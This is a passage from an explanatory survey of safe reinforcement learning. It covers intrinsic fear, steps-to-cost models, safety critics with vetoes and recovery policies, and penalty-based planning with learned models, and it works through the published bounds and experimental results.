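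The right fear radius depends on how much warning the agent needs. Lipton and colleagues found that intrinsic fear doesn't help when it penalises only states from which catastrophe is already inevitable. A radius counted in steps doesn't depend on whether the agent can still avoid catastrophe. At 30 m/s, for example, the braking car covers 15 m per step and needs 90 m to stop. If it hits a wall at that speed, a fear radius of 5 marks the last 75 m as dangerous, but the car can't stop in time from any of those positions. At 10 m/s, the same radius marks the last 25 m, although the car can stop in 10 m.

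A large radius causes problems early in training. In the balancing game Cart-Pole, early episodes last fewer than 20 steps, so with a radius of 20 every state goes on the danger list and training breaks down. To avoid this, Lipton and colleagues raised the fear factor gradually from zero, over the first million steps in Cart-Pole and the first thousand in Adventure Seeker.

### How much reward the fear can cost

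A penalty changes the task, so the policy that is best with the penalty may be worse at the original job. In a 2018 revision of their paper, Lipton and colleagues put a limit on this loss. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η(π) be the average reward per step of a policy π in the original task. Let π* be the best policy for the original task and π_F the best policy once the fear penalty is included. Theorem 1 states that if π* is in the danger zone at most a share ε of the time, then

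η(π_F) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

A danger score is at most 1, and an accurate danger model gives 0 outside the danger zone, so the penalty lowers the score of π* by at most λε per step. π_F is the best policy for the task with the penalty included, so it scores at least as well there as π*. Removing the penalty can only raise the score of π_F.

Suppose the best policy spends 1 percent of its time in the danger zone (ε = 0.01). With λ = 0.5, which Lipton and colleagues used for Atari games, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step, which is negligible. With λ = 40, it could lose 0.4 per step, or two fifths of the reward scale. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.005 with λ = 40 would require the best policy to spend no more than one step in 8,000 in the danger zone.

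The actual loss can be much smaller than the theorem's limit. In Adventure Seeker, a player who moves right five times climbs about 0.05, so the danger zone near the top begins at roughly 0.95, or a little lower because of the noise. An agent that hovers around 0.90 to avoid it gives up only about 0.05 in reward per step. The theorem is reassuring for tasks where good behaviour stays well away from danger. It is of little use for a barber robot, an example from Lipton and colleagues, because giving the closest shave means coming very close to cutting the customer. The theorem also limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes.

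Theorem 1 assumes an accurate danger model, and Theorem 2 allows for a learned one. Its proof uses a standard result from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the danger model's average error on the states that the agent visits is at most

3200 × (VC + log(1/δ)) / N,

where N is the number of training examples and VC is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of labels the classifier can fit. The result is very loose. For a VC dimension of 100, which is small for a neural network, and a δ of 0.05, an error of at most 0.01 would take about 33 million examples. It also applies only to the policy that produced the examples. Each update changes the policy and with it the states that the agent visits, so Lipton and colleagues add a term for the difference between one policy's states and the next's. The danger model is therefore least certain just after the agent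 has changed its behaviour.

### Results in simple games

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game, while the ordinary deep Q-network never stopped.

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for each step. It fails if the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. An ordinary deep Q-network typically had 4,000 to 5,000 failures. With intrinsic fear and a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others kept failing. Lipton and colleagues found that in the bad runs, the danger warning came exactly five moves before each failure, too late to prevent it. In the good runs, the danger score was often between 0.1 and 0.5 well before the end.

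They therefore raised the radius to 20, and the agents did far better than ordinary ones. Part of the benefit is an earlier warning. A wide radius can also put similar states on both lists, because the agent sometimes recovers from them and sometimes doesn't. The danger model gives such states a middling score, so the agent can back away from a gradual rise in the score instead of a sudden jump.

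The 2018 revision added three Atari games, with a radius of 5, a fear factor of 0.5 and every lost life counted as a catastrophe:

- In Asteroids, where the player must shoot rocks without hitting them, intrinsic fear clearly improved on the ordinary agent.
- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.
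- In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and has to surface for air, intrinsic fear raised the score considerably but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent found a way of playing in which extra points were worth the lost lives. This is the same problem as with the taxi that earns more by driving recklessly and paying its fines. Intrinsic fear applies a penalty in the moments before the accident, but enough reward can still outweigh it. In Freeway, an agent that has never scored has no successful policy to forget, so the penalty must have helped by giving it something to learn from before its first points.

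All these agents had to experience catastrophes before they could predict them. Both lists start empty, so the danger model has no example of danger until the first accident. Even the good runs in Cart-Pole included a few hundred failures. The child in the comparison is scolded before anyone is hurt, but this agent gets no such early warning. That is acceptable in a simulator, but Sanchez and colleagues object that visiting dangerous states may damage a real robot. Each kind of catastrophe also needs its own examples. A danger model trained only on examples of the pole falling won't necessarily give a high score when the cart nears the edge of the screen.

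### Predicting how many steps remain

A penalty can also make an agent too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied agents that stop trying to do the task after early failures, and attributed this partly to primacy bias, the tendency of early experience to have a lasting influence on what a network learns.

Mani and colleagues use the example of Island Navigation, in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and gets a heavy penalty if it steps into water. They used four layouts so that the agent couldn't memorise a route. After its first few falls into the water, a deep Q-network gave low values to all squares, wet or dry. It then spent its episodes stepping back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, which kept it out of the water but never got it to the goal. The same thing happened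 in a harder task, where a robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. When they trained the hand with CPO and set the permitted cost at 0.01, it learned not to move. Resetting the network from time to time is a known remedy for primacy bias, but in their test it led to many more failures.

They then gave the Island Navigation agent the distance from its square to the nearest water as an extra input. The penalty stayed the same, but the agent now learned low values for squares next to the water and high values for squares three steps away. It explored more of the island and found the best policy. The network can use the distance to connect the penalty to being close to water, instead of having to learn what the bad squares have in common from pictures of the grid and only a few falls.

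In most tasks, nobody supplies such a distance, so the agent has to learn it. Mani and colleagues train a steps-to-cost model, which takes a state and predicts how many steps remain until the next failure. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps that passed before the agent reached an unsafe state. If the episode contained no failure, the label is the longest distance the model covers, which is 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. The model groups the possible distances in fours and outputs a probability for each group, so a maximum of 40 steps gives 10 probabilities. Training raises the probability of the group that contains the label.

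The algorithm then appends these probabilities to the state and gives both to the policy as input. It doesn't subtract anything from the reward or block any action. The underlying learning algorithm still has its own penalty or cost limit, and the extra input helps it learn where that penalty applies.

A set of probabilities carries more information than a single danger score. Suppose 30 percent of past visits to a state ended in failure. A single score is 0.3 whether the failures came after 2 steps or after 35, but the agent should brake immediately in the first case and needs only a little care in the second. When Mani and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single score for the current policy, the agent did no better than plain CPO, which already estimates expected cost internally. Probabilities learned only from the current policy's behaviour helped, but less than those learned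 from a mixture of recent policies.

They tested the method on four main tasks, adding it to several existing algorithms. The results for CPO, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Task | What counts as unsafe | Performance without and with the model | Safety during training without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Dropping the pen | Return of 4,154 and 7,176 | 6,667 and 4,797 failures |
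| Driving in simulated traffic | Any collision | Success rate of 9% and 47% | Total cost of 2,715 and 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal | Entering a hazard zone | Return of 6.3 and 11.6 | Cost of 1.61 and 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Pressing buttons in order | Wrong buttons, hazards and moving obstacles | Return of 0.9 and 2.2 | Cost of 1.64 and 1.53 per 100 steps |

Performance improved a lot, but safety improved less. The agents dropped the pen 28 percent less often, but they still dropped it almost 4,800 times. In the two navigation tasks, cost fell by only about 7 percent. The 47 percent success rate also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. These results support the claim that the model reduces over-caution, since the agents achieved much more without becoming less safe. They are weaker support for using the method where each failure has serious consequences.

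The model also made learning faster, and part of what it learns carries over to new tasks. Mani and colleagues trained a steps-to-cost model on the button task, froze it and used it in the goal task, where a new agent learned faster than with plain CPO. A model trained on the goal task from the start gave better final results, because hazards are distributed differently in the two tasks. When the transferred model continued to learn, final performance was about the same as with the model trained from the start, and the agent met the cost limit sooner.

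Mani and colleagues train the steps-to-cost model only on recent experience, because data from very old policies may no longer be relevant, whereas Lipton and colleagues keep every danger state. Under the newer scheme, an agent that went long enough without a failure would lose all its examples of failure. Its steps-to-cost model could then stop recognizing danger, which is the problem intrinsic fear was meant to solve.

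In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested the method on recorded traffic from the Waymo and NuPlan datasets. They replayed the recordings in a simulator where other road users react to the car, trained five algorithms with and without the steps-to-cost model, and compared them on 1,000 new scenarios. Cost in this test comes from collisions and leaving the road.

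The results were mixed. On the Waymo recordings, an algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian reached its destination 90 percent of the time instead of 81, and its average cost fell from 2.03 to 1.54. CPO, which had gained so much in the earlier tests, became more cautious, and its cost fell from 2.00 to 1.52 while its success rate fell from 88 to 82 percent. On the NuPlan recordings, two of the five algorithms became much less safe. The cost of one, TRPO-PID, rose from 2.49 to 5.17, although it reached its destination more often. For comparison, replaying the recorded drivers' actions gave an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant, but their test compares scenarios, not training runs, and they trained each agent only four times. A designer would have to test the method with their own algorithm and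 roads before relying on it.

The clearest benefit was resistance to sensor noise. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added small random errors to the distance readings, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, while CPO with the steps-to-cost model stayed below 3. They tested only one simple kind of noise, which does not represent the effects of rain or fog well.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in counting steps. At the start of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state, failure is already unavoidable, but it is so many steps away that the model rates the agent's current state as safe. The same happens when the small plane enters a cave with no exit. Mani and colleagues consider such cases unusual for robots and other high-risk agents. In their driving task, extending the horizon beyond about 50 steps did not improve results further.

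## Estimating the chance of later failure and acting on the estimate

The danger model of Lipton and colleagues is a fixed-window classifier that gives every state inside the fear radius the same label. A safety critic is a direct danger model that instead estimates the discounted chance of later failure, so its score fades with distance from the failure. It learns as a value function does, updating each estimate using the estimate at the next step. It scores state-action pairs, so an agent can check an action before taking it.

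### How a safety critic learns

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety critic, Q_safe(s, a), to estimate the discounted chance of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A failure signal is 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else, and an episode ends at the first failure. A future that fails k steps after the current state has the value γ_safe^k, where γ_safe is a discount factor below 1, and a future without failure has the value 0. The critic estimates the average of these values over possible futures.

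In a failure state k is 0, so the score is 1. From any other state the agent moves to a next state s′, where its policy chooses an action a′. Every later failure is one step nearer from s′ than it was from s, so the score at s is the average score at s′ multiplied by γ_safe:

- Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state
- Q_safe(s, a) = γ_safe × E[Q_safe(s′, a′)] otherwise

Here E is the average over what might happen next. Suppose γ_safe is 0.9 and an action leads to a crash half the time and to a state that scores 0.2 the other half. The action then scores 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54.

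During training, the algorithm takes a stored step, calculates the right-hand side using the critic's current estimate for s′, and moves the estimate for s towards the result. Unlike a fixed-window classifier, it doesn't need to know how the episode ended. It can also combine experiences. If a car once crashed after skidding on a patch of ice, the critic can raise its estimate for every road leading to that ice, including roads the car has always driven safely. But mistakes spread in the same way, because each estimate is built on another.

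Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic mainly on recent episodes in which it was already screening the agent's actions, because a score learned from a less skilled agent's record overstates the danger for a more skilled one.

### How the discount factor sets the warning time

An action that is certain to lead to failure in k steps scores γ_safe^k, where γ_safe is the discount factor. Suppose an agent refuses any action that scores above 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.6, an action certain to lead to failure scores 0.36 at two steps and 0.22 at three, so the agent refuses it only if the failure is at most two steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent refuses it if the failure is up to 119 steps away.

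A warning two steps before the collision comes too late for the braking car. At 10 m/s and 14 m from the wall, holding speed for one more step makes a collision certain at the fourth step. With a discount factor of 0.6, that action scores 0.13, which is too low to raise the alarm. By the time the alarm sounds, braking can't prevent the crash. Raising the alarm five steps ahead, which is enough at 10 m/s, requires a discount factor of at least 0.79. At 30 m/s, the car needs 13 steps of warning, which requires a discount factor of about 0.92.

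A low discount factor also hides immediate risks. An action with a 45 percent chance of a crash at the next step, and no danger otherwise, scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and also passes.

A discount factor near 1 has the opposite problem. Suppose an agent is still learning and has a 1 percent chance of crashing at each step, wherever it is. The score x of every state then satisfies x = γ_safe × (0.01 + 0.99x), which gives the last column of this table:

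| Discount factor | Alarm before a certain failure, threshold 0.3 | Score of an ordinary state, 1% crash risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 steps | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 23 steps | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 119 steps | 0.50 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the alarm goes off everywhere, so it no longer helps this agent choose. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) reports a similar effect in plots of safety critics for simple navigation tasks. Raising the discount factor made the score rise earlier on the way to an obstacle, but raising it too far produced high scores across so much of the map that safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart.

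The score is hard to interpret at any discount factor because it combines the likelihood of failure with the delay before it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score of 0.3 can mean a 30 percent chance of failure at the next step or an 82 percent chance of failure in 100 steps. The threshold and the discount factor therefore have to be chosen together. Srinivasan and colleagues use a default discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, which give six steps of warning before a certain failure. They tuned both values during pre-training because testing them on the real task would be unsafe.

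### Rejecting risky actions

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, first trains the agent where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a real robot that moves slowly. In this pre-training phase, the agent learns an easier version of the task while the critic learns from the agent's failures. The agent favours actions that score just below the threshold, because they reveal the most about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

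The agent then moves to the target task. At each step it draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those that score above the threshold and samples from the rest according to their probability under the policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these lowest-scoring actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from collecting much reward for the rest of the episode. SQRL also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so the agent should discard fewer candidates over time.

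Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems:

- An agent with unsteady steps had to reach a goal, either across a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It fell in about 1 percent of cases while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5 percent of the time, while an agent that had the same pre-training but no critic fell about three times as often.
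- A robot hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube had to turn it further. It dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the agent without a critic dropped it more and got better at the task.

The agent took more risk when the threshold was higher. With a threshold of 0.05 it walked around the lava pits, and with 0.2 it walked between them.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that, under four assumptions, the discounted chance of failure stays below the threshold throughout training on the new task. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover everything the agent later encounters. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure at the next step does so with a probability above the threshold, and that every state outside the failure set has at least one action that can lead to another state outside it.

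The braking car violates the last assumption because, just before impact, every action leads to the wall. In a deterministic environment, the assumption rules out all irrecoverable states, which are the states for which an agent most needs a warning. The coverage assumption is also doubtful for a robot that is learning to walk faster than it ever has. Srinivasan and colleagues say that they use these assumptions only for the proof, so the fall rates measured in the experiments are better evidence for SQRL than the theorem is.

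### Overestimating risk on purpose

An agent that pursues reward will tend to find the actions whose risk the critic underestimates, much as the Road Runner agent found the corner that its Blocker had never learned about. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, respond by making the critic err on the side of caution. Their critic minimises

α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of the policy's actions) + ½ × average squared error.

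The squared error measures the usual difference between the two sides of the safety critic's equation. The first term raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions the agent has already tried, with α setting the strength. If the policy starts to favour an action with little data behind it, that action gets a higher risk score than it would from the data alone.

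Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest score, whether or not any candidate meets the threshold. The threshold tightens after failures and equals (1 − γ)(χ − V), where γ is the discount factor, χ is the permitted chance of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and χ was 0.03. The threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures. If more than 3 percent of episodes end in failure, it falls below zero and no action can meet it.

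Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing an upright block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Two of those earlier methods also brought failures close to zero, but took longer.

Failures didn't stop completely, even with χ set to 0, because this critic too has to learn from some failures first. Failure rates dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Stronger overestimation wouldn't solve this, because if the critic rated every action as too dangerous, an agent that only takes actions rated safe would never act. The search stops at 100 candidates for this reason.

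The method comes with an upper limit on the chance of failure after each update of the policy:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error in measuring the failure rate, Δ is the average overestimate, δ limits how much one update may change the policy, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. The paper guarantees only that ε_C is at most 2. With ε_C = 2 and the experimental settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 2,800. Cancelling that term would take an average overestimate of about 28, but the critic's scores can't exceed 1. The formula correctly shows that small updates and cautious estimates help, but with these settings it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

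### Handing over to a backup

A veto works only if the task policy also proposes a safer action. A policy that has learned to drive fast may propose 100 actions that all involve driving fast. The alternative is a backup policy, a separate policy used only to get the agent out of danger.

Hans and colleagues proposed this combination in 2008 for their simulated gas turbine. Their safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took an action and then switched to the backup policy. If that reward is below −1, the action is unsafe. Unlike a discounted score, this minimum gives a fatal step the same weight however far ahead it is.

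They tried two backup policies. One was a simple rule that increases fuel when it is at or below 0.4 and otherwise decreases it. The other was learned from a 324-step demonstration. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have looked for the highest total reward, so they changed its equation to look for the highest minimum:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min(r, max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′)),

where r is the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent explored much of the state space with both backups, without a single fatal step. It explored less with the learned backup, which was weaker, because the safety function rejected actions from which a better backup could have recovered. A poor backup therefore makes the agent more timid, provided that the safety function knows how poor it is.

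Thananjeyan and colleagues applied the same idea with neural networks and camera images. Their method, Recovery RL, trains a task policy for reward alone and a recovery policy to minimise the safety critic's score. When the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations that the researchers produce on purpose, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.

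When the recovery policy intervenes, the algorithm records the outcome as if it had followed from the action that the task policy proposed. For example, if the task policy proposes driving at the wall and the recovery policy steers the agent away, the algorithm records the agent's movement away from the wall as the result of the proposal. The task policy can then learn that such proposals do not help it make progress. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

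In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. In a task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, Recovery RL worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. In the same task, the recovery policy did much better when it planned with a learned dynamics model than when it followed the critic, possibly because planning compensates for errors in the critic's scores.

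The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using low-resolution camera images. The critic first learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them violations. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method. The result is promising, but it is based on three training runs per method, and the robot first had to hit the obstacles hundreds of times under supervision.

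Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The warning times below follow from their settings:

| Task | Discount factor and threshold | Warning before a certain failure | Violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 and 0.15 | 2 steps | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 0.85 and 0.35 | 6 steps | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 and 0.25 | 8 steps | 27% |
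| Maze seen through a camera | 0.6 and 0.05 | 5 steps | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 and 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation. In the block-lifting task it raised the alarm almost every time, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure. A late alarm counts as a recovery failure, so these percentages can't show whether the recovery policy was weak or the alarm came too late. In the maze, with two steps of warning, a late alarm is a plausible explanation.

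### What newer work has changed

Later researchers have tried to strengthen the backup. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) first train the backup to make evasive movements from arbitrary starting positions. They then use it both to estimate the risk of a collision and to supply the replacement action, so the estimate reflects what the backup can do. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several backup policies to guarantee safe exploration and trains another to enlarge the region where the guarantee holds. This addresses the excessive caution that Hans and colleagues found with their weaker backup.

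*EigenSafe* (2025) argues that learned critics are often not calibrated to the probability of staying safe, so their assessments tend to be inconsistent. Removing the discount doesn't help much, because in a random environment the chance of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state, so it can't be used to compare states.

*FAITH* (2026) trains its critic on the safest available continuation instead of the agent's usual behaviour, so a poor task policy no longer makes every state look dangerous. The task policy learns from reward alone, while a learned filter corrects its actions. If the critic finds no safe action, the filter tries to minimise harm. The paper acknowledges that discounting and approximation errors make the critic a practical estimate, not a certificate of safety.

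False alarms have also occurred in tests on rough ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two critics for a simulated four-legged robot, both with a fixed window instead of a discount. The first scores the next state predicted by a standard dynamics model, and the second scores the current state and action directly. On uneven terrain with stronger disturbances, the predicted state was sometimes far from the actual one, and the first critic triggered unnecessary corrections. The second critic performed better.

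*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) adds insufficient evidence as a second reason to intervene. Its critic estimates both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence. Shithil and Liu considered predicting outcomes with a world model, but argue that scarce data on unsafe events can make its predictions too optimistic. Their recovery policy learns from recordings of a person steering the robot out of states close to failure, so the robot doesn't have to experiment in those states.

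Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm inserting a USB plug. It had 13.4 to 57.1 percent fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based learning, and the highest final task success of the methods compared. SEVI stores the actions the robot actually carried out, without the relabelling that was essential to Recovery RL. Relabelling may matter less when the task policy starts from demonstrations, as it does here. Shithil and Liu don't promise zero violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. The recovery policy may also have little training data for the unfamiliar situations that trigger a handover.

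### Choosing a response

An agent can respond to a high danger score in four ways, and each depends on something different:

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | The right size of penalty and enough time to learn | Reward outweighs the penalty, or the agent stops trying |
| Veto | An accurate score and a safe alternative among the proposals | Every proposal is dangerous |
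| Backup policy | An early alarm and a backup that works from there | The backup can't prevent the failure |
| Asking a person | Time to answer and a person who knows what to do | The answer comes too late or is wrong |

A penalty is the simplest method to add, and it doesn't slow the agent down once training is over. But it can't stop the action the agent is about to take, and its size is hard to get right. When Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a simple penalty for violations for comparison, the best value ranged from 20 in one task to 3,000 in another. Recovery RL was less sensitive to its threshold.

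Neuroscientists also study how strongly fear should influence behaviour. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, simulated an agent that learns fear separately from reward and combines the two with an adjustable weight. Of three fixed weights, 0.5 was the safest, but the agent reached its goal more slowly than it did with a lower weight. At 0.9, the agent wandered instead of pursuing the goal, and did so for so long that it also suffered more harm. A weight that fell as outcomes became more predictable was almost as safe as 0.5 and much more efficient. It also best explained how people behaved in a virtual-reality experiment with mild electric shocks. For an artificial agent, these results favour a penalty that starts high and falls with experience. Lipton and colleagues used the reverse schedule to address a different problem, which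 was that a danger model that had not yet learned anything could make early training break down.

A veto acts immediately, but it prevents failure only if the action that replaces the refused one succeeds. Suppose the braking car learned on dry roads to refuse "hold speed" within 15 m of a wall at 10 m/s. On a wet road with half the braking power, it correctly refuses at 14 m and brakes at full force, but it needs 20 m to stop and hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s. The veto makes the crash milder but doesn't prevent it. Designers should therefore test a backup before relying on it, starting from the states in which the veto triggers and under the worst conditions they expect.

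Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a person when a good recovery policy is too hard to learn, since in most of their tasks the critic signaled danger before the violation. That would work for a robot that can safely stand still while it waits. With only two to eight steps of warning, a moving robot would still need a backup policy to keep it safe until the person responded. SEVI avoids the delay by collecting human demonstrations in advance, but these can cover only the kinds of trouble that somebody thought to record.

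## Planning with a learned model whose dynamics are altered at unsafe states

An agent with a dynamics model can meet unrecorded trouble in its own predictions, where nothing breaks.

The simplest form of this lookahead covers a single step. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) describes such an agent for Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing game. One neural network predicts the next state for each possible action, another scores the danger of each predicted state, and the agent takes the action with the lowest score. The scores come from failed episodes, where the last state gets a 1, each earlier state gets a little less, and states far from the end get 0. The agent learned to balance the pole in fewer steps than several model-free algorithms.

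This agent ignores reward, which works in Cart-Pole because the only goal is to keep the pole upright. The same approach would fail for a delivery robot, because the least dangerous action would always be to stay in the depot.

### Failure as a state that pays −C for ever

Thomas and colleagues alter the model instead of the reward. Their method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), plans with a model in which every action in a failure state leads back to that state and gives a reward of −C, forever. All other states keep their predicted dynamics and ordinary reward. Real failures are rarely permanent, since someone can usually pick up a fallen robot. But treating them as permanent stops the agent from offsetting the penalty with later rewards, as a reckless taxi might cover its fines with extra fares.

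C has to be large enough that the agent prefers any safe action to any unsafe one. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it, and unsafe if it leads to a failure state or an irrecoverable one. For now, we assume that the environment is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the model predicts this result perfectly. All rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount factor.

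An unsafe action looks most attractive if the agent earns r_max at every step and failure comes as late as possible. Thomas and colleagues assume that failure comes after at most H* steps, and from then on the agent pays C for ever. The discounted total is at most

(r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H*) / (1 − γ).

A safe action looks least attractive if the agent earns only r_min for ever after, which adds up to r_min / (1 − γ). The agent prefers the safe action if the first total is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives the condition

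C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

Strictly, the exponent should be H* + 1, because H* is counted from the irrecoverable state and the action that leads there adds a step. The difference is small. With rewards from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an H* of 10, it raises the minimum from 0.11 to 0.12.

The same settings give these values for longer delays, using the published formula:

| H* | Most the agent can earn before failing | C must exceed | Total cost of failing, from the moment it happens |
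|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 63 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 99 | 151 | 15,100 |

A penalty of 0.11 per step is enough to cancel the gains from ten steps of reckless behaviour, even though the reward can reach 1 per step. Those ten steps earn at most 9.6, and the penalty continues for ever.

With an H* of 500, the agent can collect almost all the discounted reward it could ever earn before anything goes wrong. By then, discounting has cut the weight of the penalty to less than 1 percent. The required penalty therefore grows exponentially with the delay, and C + r_max doubles about every 69 steps. A discounted total represents distant dangers poorly, because they barely affect the agent's choices unless the penalty is enormous.

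Whether an unsafe state counts as distant depends on the discount factor and the length of a step. At 30 m/s, the braking car takes 12 half-second steps to stop, so C must exceed 0.13. If the car instead makes a decision every hundredth of a second, those 6 seconds contain 600 steps and C must exceed 415. Raising the discount factor lowers the C required. At 0.999, C must exceed only 0.65 for an H* of 500, but the agent then has to estimate rewards over a much longer future.

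The minimum C also depends on the range of rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, C must exceed 1.11 for an H* of 10. With a C of 0.5, an agent that expected to lose 1 point per step would do better to crash at once and lose half a point per step.

Ray and colleagues objected that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety, and this is still true for most tasks. The formula for C is meant to produce zero failures in a deterministic environment, and it requires the value of H*, which designers usually don't know.

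In theory, a designer who doesn't know H* can just choose a huge penalty. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that in deterministic systems, under mild conditions, some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe, and any larger penalty works as well. But they warn that in practice a very large penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, a larger C made their simulated robots fail less often but learn the task more slowly.

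### Random outcomes

Thomas and colleagues derive a new condition on C for random environments, where an action counts as unsafe if it carries an unavoidable risk of at least p. They assume that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q.

The derivation doesn't give a usable penalty. A large C can meet the condition only if qγ^H is greater than p, yet Thomas and colleagues note that q can't exceed p. Suppose p is 10 percent, one action has a 9.9 percent chance of immediate failure, and another has a 10.1 percent chance of failure ten steps later. Discounting makes the second risk look smaller, and a larger penalty doesn't change that.

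A guarantee for random environments needs a minimum difference in risk between good and bad behaviour. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build this into their formula for tasks that end at either a goal or an unsafe state. They don't discount rewards, and they use a single penalty on entering an unsafe state:

penalty = (r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability.

The diameter is the largest expected length of an episode, in steps. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the diameter is 10, the penalty is 10 in a deterministic task and 100 when controllability is 0.1.

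One of the paper's examples shows why the diameter matters. An agent loses 1 point per step and is two steps from the goal but only one step from an unsafe state. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is 2 points or less, the agent goes there to save a step.

Calculating the diameter and controllability would require knowledge of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty from its own value function. In random environments, the estimate grows as the agent enters unsafe states. This method makes the penalty easier to set, but the agent no longer anticipates its first failures.

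### Planning for the worst next state

A learned model is never perfect, so in their theory Thomas and colleagues let the model predict a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a), instead of a single one. They call the model calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state and action.

The agent then judges each action by the worst state in the set:

Q(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ min_{s′ in T̂(s, a)} max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

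Here r̃ is the altered reward, which is −C in a failure state. The minimum makes the agent expect the worst possible next state, while the maximum means that it still expects to choose the best action from there. Each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single solution.

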